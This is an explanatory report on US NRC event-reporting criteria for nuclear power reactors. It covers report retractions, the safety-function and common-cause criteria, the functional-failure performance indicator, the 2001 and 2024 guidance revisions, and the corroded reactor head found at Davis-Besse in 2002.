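A licensee often has to decide whether to call before its engineers have finished their analysis. In eight hours, they may be able to find a gap in a wall but not calculate whether the building would still have performed its safety function in an accident. Under the NRC handbook, licensees should therefore act, and report if necessary, without waiting for proof, once they no longer have a reasonable expectation that the equipment is operable or once significant doubts arise. If they are unsure whether something is reportable, NRC policy is to report it.

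Such a policy will produce some unnecessary calls, which the licensee can retract by telephoning again and explaining why. There is no fixed time limit, but the NRC expects the second call soon after the engineers or managers finish their review.

In one handbook example about fuel cladding, a licensee tested fuel assemblies for leaks during a shutdown, confirmed that 4 were leaking, and found 12 more that might be. It had tested the 12 only once, but it called the NRC because the damage appeared widespread. More tests showed that the suspicious readings came from radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel. The licensee discussed the results with the NRC's regional office and retracted the notification, which the handbook describes as appropriate. If the licensee had waited for the extra tests and they had confirmed the damage, the NRC would have learned about a serious problem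 late.

At 22:50 on 9 September 2025, staff at Millstone Unit 2 found degraded sealant around an access cover in the ventilation ductwork, which appeared to leave a direct path from the building around the containment to the open air. The technical specifications allowed the licensee 24 hours to deal with the problem, and it telephoned the NRC at 05:23 the next morning. It retracted the notification on 12 September, after looking at the design of the covers and how they sat in place and concluding that there was "reasonable assurance" that the building could still control a release.

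The licensee still described the sealant as degraded when it retracted the report, and by then was referring to the covers of three dampers, up from one in the first call. It had decided only that the building would still have worked. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 09, 2025* (2025) marks the event as retracted and keeps the original description alongside the explanation, so readers can see what the licensee first believed and why it changed its mind. By contrast, the NRC deletes cancelled LERs from its LER database.

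Retracting a report is a small burden for the licensee compared with the risk of calling late, but licensees could also use retractions to play down embarrassing reports. To limit this, the NRC expects a sound, logical reason for retracting. If the licensee called because it had judged equipment inoperable, it should explain why that judgement changed. The public still has to trust much of the explanation. The Unit 2 retraction includes no measurements of the covers or estimates of how much air could have leaked past them, so only someone with access to the plant or its records, such as the resident inspector, could check the conclusion.

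## Reports that a safety function could have failed

No accident put Millstone's secondary containment to the test in 2024. The licensee had to report its faults because the enclosure might not have controlled a release if one had occurred. The Code of Federal Regulations requires an LER for anything that "could have prevented the fulfillment" of one of four safety functions:

- shut down the reactor and keep it safely shut down
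- remove residual heat, which the fuel keeps producing after shutdown
- control the release of radioactive material
- mitigate the consequences of an accident

This criterion is 10 CFR 50.73(a)(2)(v), and the eight-hour criterion that Millstone cited by telephone is its counterpart. The cause may be a failed part, a mistake, a bad procedure or a design flaw that an engineer finds on paper. The next paragraph, (vi), exempts a single failed component if the same system has a working backup.

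### The test for "could have"

Nearly any fault could have disabled a safety system if enough other things had gone wrong at the same time. The NRC therefore asks whether there was a "reasonable expectation" that the fault would have stopped the system from doing its job. Its handbook also contains phrases such as "would have", "alone could have" and "reasonable doubt", and the agency's staff wants licensees to read them all as the same standard, though they are not obviously the same. An engineer who thinks a pump had a one in three chance of failing may well doubt that it would have worked, without expecting it to fail.

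In the 2013 edition of the handbook, the NRC avoided much of this difficulty by linking the criterion to operability. A plant must report if the equipment was inoperable when the technical specifications required it to be operable, the reason was an error, failure or deficiency, and no redundant equipment in the same system was operable. Equipment that is degraded but still operable does not meet the criterion. Plants have to decide whether equipment is operable anyway, so they can often use a decision their shift staff have already made to judge whether the safety function could have failed.

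The NRC's *Event Reporting Guidelines* of 2000, the previous edition of the handbook, do not require the licensee to assume an additional random failure, but the licensee must consider the other conditions that existed at the plant. It does not have to study how its systems might interact, but it must report any interactions it finds in routine work. Planned maintenance and testing are exempt if they follow an approved procedure and the specifications, unless staff discover a fault that would have made the equipment inoperable anyway.

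Licensees must report even when a different system provides a backup. For example, a licensee must report equipment failures that make a plant's onsite emergency power inoperable, even if offsite power is still available. Some safety systems, including the high-pressure coolant injection system at boiling-water reactors, have only one train. A fault that makes such a train inoperable is reportable even while the specifications allow the reactor to keep running. In one of the handbook's examples, a licensee found a faulty flow controller in the high-pressure coolant injection system and telephoned the NRC within 28 minutes.

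If a system depends on an operator to start it, the NRC treats the operator as a component of that system, so the operator's failure to act can be reportable.

The NRC has narrowed which equipment the criterion covers. In 2000 the criterion included any system that the specifications required for one of the four functions, whether or not the plant classed the system as "safety-related". The 2013 edition covers only safety-related equipment that the specifications require and that the plant's safety analysis relies on to mitigate an accident. In 2000 the NRC treated a loss of offsite power as reportable under this criterion, but the corresponding example in 2013 mentions only onsite power. The narrower scope is easier to apply, though it depends on the same classification that kept the relief valve at Three Mile Island out of Metropolitan Edison's system for tracking problems.

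### Two cooling trains

Suppose a plant has a cooling system with two trains, A and B. Each has one pump and can do the whole job alone, and the specifications require both while the reactor is running.

| What staff find | Reportable as a possible loss of the safety function? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A has failed from a random fault, and pump B works | No | Pump B could have done the job |
| Pump A is out for planned maintenance, and pump B fails a test | Yes | Neither train could have done the job, even though the causes are unrelated |
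| Pump A has seized because it contains the wrong lubricant, and pump B contains the same lubricant | Yes | Pump B would probably have failed too |
| Pump A has the wrong lubricant, and pump B has the right one | Depends on the maintenance procedure | The same error might have reached pump B |
| Both pumps are out for maintenance during a shutdown, as the specifications permit | No | The work is planned and staff have found nothing wrong |

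In an example from the NRC handbook, a standby pump seizes during a test, and staff take it apart and find the wrong lubricant. They find the same lubricant in the redundant pump. That pump has not failed, but only because nobody has needed it to run. Under the 2000 guidance, the licensee event report (LER) must discuss the redundant pump's potential failure as well as the first pump's actual failure.

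If only pump A has the wrong lubricant, whether the licensee must report it depends on what would have happened next. If the procedure tells staff to test pump A before they work on pump B, and the test reveals the error, the licensee does not have to report it. But if the procedure specifies the wrong lubricant for both pumps, and staff find out only when pump A fails in actual use, the licensee must report it. This result is sensible because only luck kept the mistake from reaching both pumps, but it is hard to reconcile with the handbook's general test because pump B was operable the whole time.

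Staff may not know the cause when failures start to appear. During a test at one reactor, a control rod stuck. Further tests found 3 more rods that would not insert and 11 that hesitated. The licensee treated each one as a separate random failure and concluded that none was reportable. But oil contamination in the plant's compressed air was causing the valves that trigger rod insertion to fail. The NRC warned other plants about the case in 1985. It considers several failures among redundant components enough reason to expect that a shared cause could have disabled the system, even if nobody has identified that cause.

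Even a random failure of pump A is reportable as a prohibited condition if it lasted longer than the specifications allow.

The duty to telephone is narrower because it applies only if the system could have failed at the time of discovery. At one plant, dirty hydraulic fluid slowed a valve that isolates the main steam pipes, so it took 7.4 seconds to close, longer than the limit. Staff discovered this during a shutdown, when the plant did not need the valve. The licensee had to send an LER because the valves might not have worked earlier, but did not have to call.

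### When engineers revise the judgement

In the case of the two badly lubricated pumps, the eight-hour limit applies if the licensee's staff declare pump B inoperable while the reactor is running, because the system then has no operable train. If they judge pump B degraded but operable, the licensee need not report a possible loss of the safety function.

Later analysis can reverse either decision. Engineers might test the lubricant and conclude that pump B would have run for as long as an accident required. The licensee could then retract its call or cancel its LER, and should explain why it believes the system was operable all along. Changing the lubricant would make pump B operable from then on, but the licensee would still have to report the earlier condition.

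Under the 2000 guidance, a system must run long enough to complete the function described in the plant's safety analysis. If that takes a day and pump B would have seized after three hours, a successful start does not show that the pump could have completed its function. In another of the handbook's examples, inspectors found worn bearings in both of a plant's emergency diesel generators. The generators had not failed, but there was reasonable doubt that they would have completed a long run under load, so the condition was reportable.

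### One cause, several trains

Redundancy protects well against independent failures but much less well against failures with a shared cause. Suppose each of two cooling trains fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both trains fail about once in 10,000 times. But if a tenth of each train's failures come from something that also disables the other, both fail about once in 1,000 times. Two further criteria therefore cover shared causes directly.

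10 CFR 50.73(a)(2)(vii) requires a licensee to report any single cause that made two independent trains inoperable in one system, or at least one independent train inoperable in each of several systems. The trains must actually have been inoperable, but the system need not have lost its function. If corrosion disables two of a plant's three cooling trains, the licensee must report it even if the third could have handled an accident alone.

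The trains must have been inoperable at the same time, though staff may discover the failures at different times. At a plant with two reactors, an emergency cooling water pump failed its flow test because barnacles and other marine growth had fouled it. Three days later a second pump failed for the same reason. The NRC classes the two failures as one reportable event with a common cause.

Whether trains count as independent under this criterion depends on the plant's safety analysis. A fault that disables train A of one system and train B of another is reportable because those trains are independent in the analysis. A fault that disables train A of both systems is not reportable under this criterion.

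The newer criterion in 10 CFR 50.73(a)(2)(ix) covers many of the remaining cases. It applies when a single cause could have prevented two or more trains in different systems from performing a safety function, whether or not the trains are independent. For example, two valves that seal pipes through the containment failed a test because the devices that controlled them had incorrect air gaps. The valves took power from the same electrical division, so the rule on independent trains did not apply. They also belonged to different systems, so each system might still have had a working valve. The licensee would have to report the failures under the newer criterion if a single cause, such as a design error, had produced both incorrect gaps.

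This criterion has two exceptions. A licensee need not report normal and expected wear, or a shared dependency that is a natural or expected consequence of the approved design. For example, two heat exchangers that become dirty at the expected rate are not reportable. A valve stem cracked three-quarters of the way through may be reportable if a similar valve in another system has a stem of the same unsuitable material. This depends on the condition of the second stem and on whether routine maintenance would have caught the problem in time.

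The guidance is less clear about damage that has not yet made equipment inoperable. The NRC's general explanation of this criterion says that degraded but operable equipment is not reportable. But in one of the NRC's examples, overstressed valve parts still worked but would eventually have failed, and the agency leaves the decision to report them to engineering judgement. A cautious licensee would probably report them. Neither shared-cause criterion has a matching requirement to telephone the NRC, so unless the event also meets another criterion, the agency may first learn of it from the LER.

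### Counting functional failures

The NRC also uses these reports to grade plants. Since 2000 it has assessed operating reactors through the Reactor Oversight Process, which combines inspection findings with numerical performance indicators. Licensees submit the indicator data voluntarily, following the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

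One indicator counts safety system functional failures, which are events or conditions that prevented, or could have prevented, any of the four safety functions. The definition matches the wording of 10 CFR 50.73(a)(2)(v). Each reactor's score is its total over the previous four quarters. For a pressurised-water reactor, a score of up to five is "green" and anything higher is "white". Unlike other indicators, this one has no "yellow" or "red" level.

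In the guideline's worked example, a reactor has 1, 3, 2 and 1 failures in successive quarters. Its indicator turns white in the third quarter, when the total reaches six, and stays white for a year.

An event that affects several systems counts as one failure. If staff discover further failures while investigating the first, those failures and the first also count as one. But if staff believe they have fixed a known problem and later learn that the system was inoperable all along, they must count more than one failure, which penalises ineffective repairs.

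The indicator is a crude measure of danger. Many of the failures it counts involve no broken equipment, and the systems it covers differ greatly in how much they affect the risk of an accident. The guideline therefore assigns no particular level of risk to the score. The count was a stopgap until someone developed an indicator tied more directly to risk. In the meantime, it might give early warning of more important equipment problems.

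### The incentive against reporting

Counting reports gives licensees a reason to avoid making them. A white indicator can move a reactor to a different column of the Action Matrix, the table the NRC uses to decide how closely to oversee each plant. The licensee is the first to judge operability, so it is also the first to decide whether there is a failure to count. The pressure is greatest on a reactor that already has five failures, where the NRC would most want to hear about a sixth. Consumers Power objected to its fine over Palisades on similar grounds.

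The counting rules remove some of the easier ways to keep the count down. A licensee cannot avoid the count by reporting an event under another criterion, because it must check whether the event was also a functional failure. This rule was needed because licensees had not always marked every applicable criterion on earlier LERs. Licensees must also take questions about the meaning of the NRC's reporting handbook to the responsible NRC branch, not to the question-and-answer process for the indicators, though they can still use that process to ask how to count an event. One such question on an NRC list, number 16-03, is about potential functional failures related to protection against debris thrown by tornadoes.

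Another rule makes it less risky to report early. If a licensee declares a system inoperable and later analysis shows that the system would have worked, the event does not count. A plant can therefore call the NRC before its engineers are certain. But the rule also gives the plant a reason to look hard for an analysis showing that the equipment would have worked, and less reason to pay for one that might reveal a failure.

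The NRC values the indicators partly because they are hard to dispute. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the agency's executive director to its commissioners, describes performance indicators as generally involving "minimal subjectivity". That description is fair for a count of reactor trips but much less convincing for functional failures, which depend on what an engineer could reasonably have expected.

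The industry's recent complaints about the performance indicators have been about their relevance and the work they require. Geary (2025), in *Summary of the Performance Indicator Public Workshop Held on June 5, 2025*, reports that company representatives wanted the indicators to reflect risk better. They also warned that data for the NRC needs more checking than the data they already give the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. NRC staff suggested that some indicators might stop affecting a plant's position in the Action Matrix and instead guide inspections. If the count of functional failures were one of these, the change would remove much of the penalty for reporting a failure. Geary records neither side arguing that the count discourages reports.

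The argument that the count discourages reporting therefore rests on the incentive, not on evidence that plants have withheld reports. The effect is plausible but probably modest, because a pressurised-water reactor can have five functional failures in a year and stay green, and failing to make a required report is itself a violation. The count is more likely to influence borderline cases, in which competent engineers could disagree about whether a pump would have lasted. Researchers could look for this by checking whether unusually many reactors report exactly five failures in a year.

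### The oversight changes of 2026

The NRC began its latest overhaul of the oversight process with a comprehensive review of the indicators. In June 2025, the options included changing thresholds, eliminating indicators and creating new ones. By February 2026, the staff had abandoned this review in favor of reviewing existing indicators case by case, which they had planned to start in January 2026. King explains that the industry thought the NRC could focus its inspections using plant data it already had access to, without new indicators. In comments published by the NRC, a commissioner called the decision to drop the comprehensive review "a missed opportunity".

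King's proposals covered inspections and the screening of inspection findings, but did not redefine the functional failure count. The commissioners approved the proposals in March, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). The NRC assessment manual issued on 14 May 2026 still has a section on performance indicators.

*Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) records that the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC in April to eliminate two other indicators. One counts reactor trips with complications. The other, the Mitigating System Performance Index, estimates how much unavailable or unreliable equipment in certain safety systems adds to the risk of core damage. The NRC acknowledged receiving the requests. If the NRC eliminated the index, it would lose a measure based on calculated risk and keep the functional failure count, which was meant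 to be used only until a more risk-based indicator was available.

The changes to inspection may still affect the count indirectly, because inspectors will have less time to find cases in which a licensee wrongly judged a weak pump operable and sent no LER. King expected the changes, together with others the commissioners had already approved, to cut direct inspection hours by 38%. A team inspection of plants' corrective action programs will take place every three years with two fewer inspectors, and the NRC has spread the work of verifying indicator data across its other inspections. The new procedures were due to start on 1 July 2026.

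## Rewriting the "degraded or unanalyzed condition" criterion

Under 10 CFR 50.73(a)(2)(ii), licensees report a seriously degraded plant or safety barrier, or an unanalyzed condition that significantly degraded plant safety. These reports can cover weaknesses that do not disable a pump or take away a safety function, such as a steel liner that has rusted through or a missing fire barrier between two sets of backup equipment. The matching criterion for telephone reports is 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(ii), which Beaver Valley used for the hole in its containment liner and Davis-Besse used for the switches on its diesel generators.

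Until January 2001, the criterion was much broader. It also covered any condition "outside the design basis of the plant", even if it mattered little to safety. The NRC deleted those words in its 2000 rule but left the remaining terms undefined, so licensees depend on the agency's handbook to interpret them. The NRC was still rewriting that part of the handbook in 2024.

### The trouble with "outside the design basis"

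*Rulemaking to Modify Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors* (Callan, 1998; SECY-98-036), a paper by the NRC's executive director on his staff's plan to rewrite the reporting rules, gave an example of the confusion these words had caused. At one plant, panels in a building were supposed to open at about 45 pounds per square foot, so that the pressure inside would not exceed the 80 pounds per square foot the building was designed to take. A panel was found that would not open at 45, although the pressure would still have stayed within the more important limit of 80. The NRC's staff argued with the licensee, and with each other, about whether this required a report.

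The rule did not settle the argument, because it set no threshold of seriousness for conditions outside the design basis. By contrast, a degraded barrier was reportable only if the degradation was serious, and an unanalyzed condition only if it significantly compromised safety. A plant's design basis contains many values, and engineers usually leave a margin between a value and the point at which something would fail. A plant could therefore be outside its design basis, and the licensee would have to report it, even with most of the margin intact.

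It also had to telephone the NRC within one hour if staff found such a condition while the reactor was running. Many of these findings came from engineering evaluations, which are hard to complete and explain in an hour. As far as Callan knew, none had required immediate action by the NRC to protect the public.

The NRC had first tried to deal with the problem through guidance. The second draft of a revised handbook, *Event Reporting Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (Allison, Harper and colleagues, 1994), dates from February 1994, but the NRC did not announce the final version until February 1998. In a letter about it, the NRC acknowledged the controversy over the design basis and wrote that the rules themselves needed revising.

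All the commissioners approved Callan's plan that May (Hoyle, 1998, *Commission Voting Record*). The agency's lawyers had supported looking closely at the reporting rules, partly because the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 provides for annual targets for reducing the information that federal agencies demand. Callan had asked whether the duty to report should cover only the design bases in a plant's main safety analysis, and whether it should apply to overall objectives, such as the 80 pounds, or to subordinate values, such as the 45. The NRC never had to answer these questions because it dropped the item.

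### The old and new wording

The final rule, the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), took effect on 23 January 2001. The table shows how it changed the criterion and its deadlines.

| | Before January 2001 | Since January 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | The plant, "including its principal safety barriers, being seriously degraded" | Unchanged |
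| Unanalyzed conditions | An unanalyzed condition that "significantly compromised" plant safety | An unanalyzed condition that "significantly degraded" plant safety |
| Design basis | A condition outside the plant's design basis | Deleted |
| Procedures | A condition that the plant's operating and emergency procedures did not cover | Deleted |
| Telephone call | Within 1 hour for anything found during operation; within 4 hours for degraded barriers and unanalyzed conditions found during a shutdown | Within 8 hours for degraded barriers and unanalyzed conditions, whenever staff find them |
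| Written report | Within 30 days | Within 60 days |
| Past conditions | No general cut-off | Only conditions that existed within three years of their discovery |

Licensees still have to report a departure from the design basis if it meets another criterion. Suppose the control panel for a diesel generator lacks the earthquake restraints its design requires. If this leaves reasonable doubt that the generator would work during and after the earthquake assumed in the safety analysis, and the fault has lasted longer than the technical specifications allow, the licensee must report it as a prohibited condition. The panel that stuck at 45 pounds per square foot would probably not need a report today, because the building would have survived.

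The NRC dropped the item on procedures because it had produced no worthwhile reports that the other criteria would have missed.

### What the qualifiers mean

One commenter complained that the proposed rule did not define "seriously degraded" or "significantly affects". Another thought licensees should be able to understand the rule without a guidance document of more than 100 pages. The NRC replied that no rule could be precise enough to cover every situation, and that the terms already took their meaning from examples, most of them in use since 1983.

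"Seriously degraded" means physical damage to the cladding, the coolant boundary or the containment, or abnormal stress on them. The examples in the 2000 notice include cladding failures that are unexpectedly numerous or have an unexpected cause, serious damage to steam generator tubes, and flaws in the coolant system's metal that the engineering code does not allow. Licensees must report abnormal stress even when it causes no visible damage, as when the pressure in a cold reactor vessel rises above the limit for its temperature but the steel does not crack.

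The containment counts as degraded if it leaks more than the technical specifications allow. Where a pipe through the wall has an inner and an outer valve, the licensee counts the smaller of the two leak rates, because the tighter valve limits what can escape. A badly leaking inner valve therefore doesn't meet the criterion by itself if the outer one seals well. At Palisades in 1979, by contrast, both valves were open.

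"Unanalyzed" can describe almost any plant condition. The NRC's commissioners pointed out in 1983 that a plant may at any time have one component out for maintenance and another with an unrepaired fault. The safety analysis probably did not consider that exact combination, so the plant is technically in an unanalyzed condition. The commissioners wanted a report only if the components were functionally related or the combination significantly compromised safety. They also excluded minor variations in individual measurements and problems with single pieces of equipment.

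Whether a condition must be reported therefore depends mostly on the phrase "significantly degraded plant safety". In its 1999 proposal, the NRC replaced "compromises" with "affects". Commenters pointed out that a change can affect safety for the better, so the agency settled on "degrades" and described this as an editorial change.

One of the 1983 examples concerns pockets of gas or steam in the cooling systems. Licensees don't have to report small pockets that an earlier analysis has shown to be harmless. They must report an accumulation that could make it harder to remove heat from the core, particularly when the coolant is circulating without pumps. They must also report pockets in instrument lines that cause false readings and mislead operators about the state of the plant, a danger familiar from Three Mile Island.

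The NRC added two examples in 2000. One is the discovery that a system does not meet the single failure criterion when it is required to. The other is missing fire barriers that leave redundant equipment without the required separation. A commenter objected that fire barriers should not be treated as equivalent to the cladding and the containment. The NRC answered that risk studies had repeatedly found fire to be a dominant contributor to risk, so safety was significantly degraded at a plant that could not count on one working set of shutdown equipment in a fire.

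### More time and a shorter memory

The longer deadline for written reports gives licensees time to finish their engineering evaluations. The NRC expected that fewer reports would need amending later, and warned licensees not to take longer over repairs.

The NRC set the deadline for the telephone call at eight hours because it would probably respond to a degraded barrier or an unanalyzed condition with something like a special inspection, which it can start within about a day. Unlike the call for a possible loss of a safety function, plants must make this one even if the condition has ended by the time staff discover it, so Davis-Besse telephoned in 2024 about switches it had replaced almost three years earlier.

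The NRC's 1999 proposal applied the three-year limit on written reports of old events to only two other criteria, those for prohibited conditions and lost safety functions. Most commenters wanted a two-year limit, roughly one refuelling cycle, on every written report. The NRC agreed to extend the limit to all written reports, including those under this criterion, but kept it at three years, the period over which it tracks performance indicators. A flaw dating from the plant's construction is still reportable if it is present when staff find it. But if workers happened to remove the flaw four years before anyone recognised it, the licensee need not report it, however serious it was.

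The NRC estimated that the two reporting rules took about 700 hours a year at each reactor, and that the amendments as a whole would save 132 of those hours a year after a one-off effort of 200 hours. On those figures, the time saved would make up for the initial effort in about a year and a half.

### Whether the NRC would lose information

The NRC itself raised the main concern about losing information. In 1999, when it proposed deleting the design-basis item, it also proposed a new criterion for degraded components so that it would still learn of design discrepancies that might be widespread. A licensee would have had to report a component whose ability to do its job was significantly degraded if the same problem could reasonably be expected in similar components at the plant.

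Most commenters strongly objected, arguing that the other criteria would catch anything significant, that "significantly degraded" was unclear, and that licensees would have to screen every failed component. The NRC kept the idea but narrowed it to cases where a single cause could have disabled trains in different systems, which became 10 CFR 50.73(a)(2)(ix). It replied that licensees would not have to screen every failure and that the new criterion would produce fewer reports than the design-basis item had.

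Because of this compromise, a licensee that finds one badly weakened component may not have to report it under the final rule, even if similar ones are suspect, unless the shared problem could have stopped two trains from working. The 1999 proposal would have required a report whenever similar components were suspect.

Among those who commented, only the State of North Carolina seems to have argued for keeping information, and its letter was about how quickly plants should report. The state's radiation protection staff advise its decision-makers independently, and the state wanted to keep the four-hour deadline for radioactive releases, for contaminated people taken to hospital, and for matters that would lead to a news release or a call to another agency. It acknowledged that state agencies might get the information directly from the plants, but thought this could be difficult during an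 incident unless the NRC required prompt reports. The NRC kept the four-hour deadline for the news-release item and extended the deadline for contaminated people to eight hours. It dropped the separate telephone report for small releases, reasoning that a release serious enough to need a prompt call would be a declared emergency.

Other states had an interest too, because many have agreements under which plants inform them of problems, and an NRC reporting requirement often triggers the state one. If a licensee no longer has to report a condition to the NRC, the state may no longer learn of it either.

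The NRC had also asked the public for examples of deleted reports that its new oversight process would need, and received none. This is weak evidence that no such reports existed, because the 27 comment letters came from 24 licensees, two utility organisations and the state of North Carolina.

The NRC's position is convincing for a single finding. One panel that opens late in a building strong enough to take the pressure does not need a public report. The position is less convincing for patterns. If the same type of panel opened late at ten plants, one of those plants might have much less margin, and its engineers would want to know what the other nine had found. They might learn this through the industry's own exchanges. But the NRC and the public are less likely to notice a pattern when each finding stays in one plant's corrective action program.

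### The handbook and its 2024 supplement

The second revision of the handbook, NUREG-1022, came out with the new rule in October 2000, and the third came out in January 2013. Neither fully settled when a licensee "discovers" a condition that it needs time to understand. A commenter on the 1999 proposal had asked the NRC to count the eight hours from "the occurrence or discovery" of a problem. The agency refused because the handbook already covered the limited cases in which a licensee had to evaluate a condition first.

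The question came up again when the NRC drafted the third revision, which used the example of a technician who sees a problem before an engineer reviews it. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that this date of discovery applied to the 60-day deadline for written reports, and that the time allowed for a telephone call starts only when the shift manager makes a determination about the condition.

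By 2023 the NRC had another reason to look at this criterion. The industry had petitioned in 2018 for fewer telephone notifications, and while the NRC was working on a rule in response, it concluded that clearer guidance on the criterion could address part of the complaint sooner. It studied notifications that licensees had retracted. In September 2024 it replaced the handbook's whole section on degraded and unanalyzed conditions with a supplement, the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (2024).

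Staff often cannot tell at first whether a barrier is seriously degraded. If the time limit for reporting starts when they notice something odd, they may have to call the NRC before they know. The NRC thought this could lead to more notifications and retractions than under other criteria, which it considered an unwarranted burden on licensees and itself.

The supplement therefore defines "discovery" for this criterion. If staff can readily see that a condition is reportable, they discover it when it occurs or when they find it. If they need further evaluation, they discover it when they complete the evaluation that supports the existence of the condition. The definition applies to the written report as well as the call, so a long evaluation postpones both. If staff clear the equipment in a first analysis but not in a later one, discovery dates from the later one.

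A draft that the NRC published in April 2024 was slightly stricter. It put discovery at the moment when the evaluation "supports" the existence of the condition, which could come well before anyone finishes the paperwork. In the final version, discovery occurs only when the evaluation is complete. The NRC sets no fixed limit on how long the evaluation may take, saying only that its pace should match the problem's potential safety significance, judged on what the licensee knows beforehand.

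The NRC also reworded some of the examples, several of which now depend on whether a safety function would be lost. In 2000, a condition was reportable if a licensee discovered that a system did not meet the single failure criterion. The 2024 example is a system required to meet that criterion that "would have failed to meet its safety function", which seems harder to meet. For example, a licensee might find that one valve failure could disable a cooling system thought to have full backup. If the valve was working, the licensee could argue that the system would have performed its safety function. The binding text of the rule has not changed, but a licensee that follows the new example closely could report fewer cases of lost redundancy.

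The supplement appears stricter than the earlier guidance on flaws in metal. The 2000 notice allowed a licensee to clear a flaw using either the engineering code's acceptance tables or the code's method for analysing flaws. The supplement refers only to the acceptance standards so, read literally, it makes a flaw that exceeds them reportable even if an analysis shows that the metal is strong enough.

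Licensees do not have to comply with the supplement, as the NRC confirmed in the notice announcing it, *Event Report Guidelines for Immediate Notification Requirements for Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* (2024). The agency had received two public comments on the draft. The commissioners' 1983 policy that a licensee in doubt should report also remains in place, although the supplement omits it when quoting the passage on engineering judgement.

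### Four findings

During a hot shutdown at one reactor, inspectors found leaks at six of the flanges where the control rod drives join the reactor vessel. The gaskets had deteriorated with age. Workers then removed a two-piece ring that held one flange together and found that about half of one piece had corroded away. Bolts could no longer grip in two of that piece's four holes. This was reportable as a seriously degraded barrier, even without evidence that the joint was about to fail, because the flange is part of the coolant boundary and the damage exceeded what the engineering code accepts. The damage was minor compared with the corroded reactor head that workers found at Davis-Besse in 2002.

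Missing fire barriers are reportable as an unanalyzed condition if one fire could reach both sets of equipment that the plant relies on to shut down safely. This applies even if no fire breaks out and all the equipment works, because the plant's safety depends on the separation that the barriers provide.

If the fire-resistant wrapping is missing from only one set, and the other set is protected in a different part of the plant, the licensee does not have to report the missing wrapping under this criterion. One fire could not disable both sets, so the plant still has the required separation. The licensee may well have promised the NRC that it would install the wrapping, and under the old design-basis item it might have had to report the omission for that reason alone.

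In the fourth finding, a licensee reported suspected fuel damage by telephone, then retracted the report after more tests. The 2013 handbook used this case as an example of an appropriate retraction, but the NRC's 2024 supplement uses it as an example of a call the licensee did not need to make. When it called, the licensee still needed further analysis to tell whether the cladding was seriously degraded, so it had not yet discovered anything reportable. The analysis then found nothing reportable.

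Waiting did no harm in that case, because the reactor was in cold shutdown and the NRC could have done little with an early warning about the fuel. A suspected flaw in the coolant boundary of a reactor at full power would be different, because the NRC might want its own inspectors to look at the evidence while the licensee was still deciding. A licensee must still call within eight hours if the suspicion makes a safety system inoperable and no redundant equipment in that system can do the job. But the cladding, the coolant pipes and the containment wall are mostly passive structures, and whether a problem with them must be reported often depends on the "degraded or unanalyzed condition" criterion. Under the new definition, the NRC may not hear about a suspected weakness in one of them until the licensee has finished studying it, unless a resident inspector notices first.

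## The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose stuck valve in 1977 had been a missed warning of Three Mile Island, found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin liner was still holding back the coolant. The licensee, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), told the NRC promptly. But the steel had been dissolving for at least four years, during which FENOC's staff noticed many signs of the damage. None of those signs led to an event notification or an LER about the reactor head.

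### How acid got through the steel

The lid, called the reactor vessel head, was a dome of low-alloy steel 6.63 inches thick. It had 69 nozzles, nickel-alloy tubes about 4 inches across that connect to the control rod drives. The coolant contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The acid does little harm when dilute, but when coolant leaks out, the water boils away and leaves concentrated acid that can dissolve ordinary steel quickly.

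At nozzle 3, coolant was leaking through cracks in the tube into the narrow gap between the tube and the head. FENOC's engineers estimated that the cracking began around 1990 and went through the tube wall between 1994 and 1996. They put the average corrosion rate at 2 inches a year. An NRC (2002) inspection team that visited the plant broadly agreed with them.

On 5 March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, a machine repairing nozzle 3 unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. The nozzle had tipped over and was leaning on the flange next to it, because much of the steel around it was gone. After workers removed the nozzle and washed away the deposits, they saw a cavity 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide. The cavity reached down to the stainless steel liner, which was between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick and bulged upward by about an eighth of an inch. The designers had included the liner to resist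 corrosion and had not relied on it to hold any pressure.

If the liner had torn, coolant would have poured out of the top of the reactor. In briefing slides from that month, NRC staff classed this as a medium loss-of-coolant accident. The plant's risk study gave such an accident a 7 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core. For the condition as a whole, the staff's first rough estimate was about a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large early release of radioactivity. The agency's final precursor analysis raised the core damage estimate to about 6 in 1,000, after adding the effects of other faults found at the plant during the same shutdown.

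### The signs before 2002

The head was hard to see because it sat inside an enclosure, and staff had to inspect and clean it through 18 openings, each 5 inches by 7. The licensee planned larger openings in 1990 but cancelled the plan in 1992. An engineer asked for them again in 1994, pointing out that only one other plant of this design still lacked them. Managers approved the request but provided no money until 1998, when they scheduled the work for 2002. They later postponed it to the following refuelling to meet a spending target.

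Leaking gaskets on the flanges above the head could also explain the boric acid on it. They had dripped for years and left white deposits. The licensee gradually replaced the gaskets, and in 1996 it found no leaking flanges. But more acid had built up since 1994, and there was still more in 1998. The NRC team concluded that this acid could not have come from the flanges, so the likely source was a leak in the pressure boundary itself. In 1996 an engineer had warned in an internal report that the old deposits made it difficult to tell a leaking flange from a cracked nozzle. Managers agreed that cracking was "a significant issue" but thought it improbable.

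In 1999 the evidence appeared more widely in the containment. Boric acid was clogging the coolers that control the air temperature there, and staff cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. Much of the acid came from an unrelated leak, which the licensee fixed in May. But the coolers needed cleaning twice more that summer, and the deposits were now rust-coloured. By November, radiation monitor filters that normally lasted a month were sometimes clogging within a day or two. The licensee sent the yellowish-brown material on them to a laboratory, which found iron oxide so fine that it had probably come from "a very small steam leak". The licensee installed large air filters in the containment and moved the monitors' sampling points.

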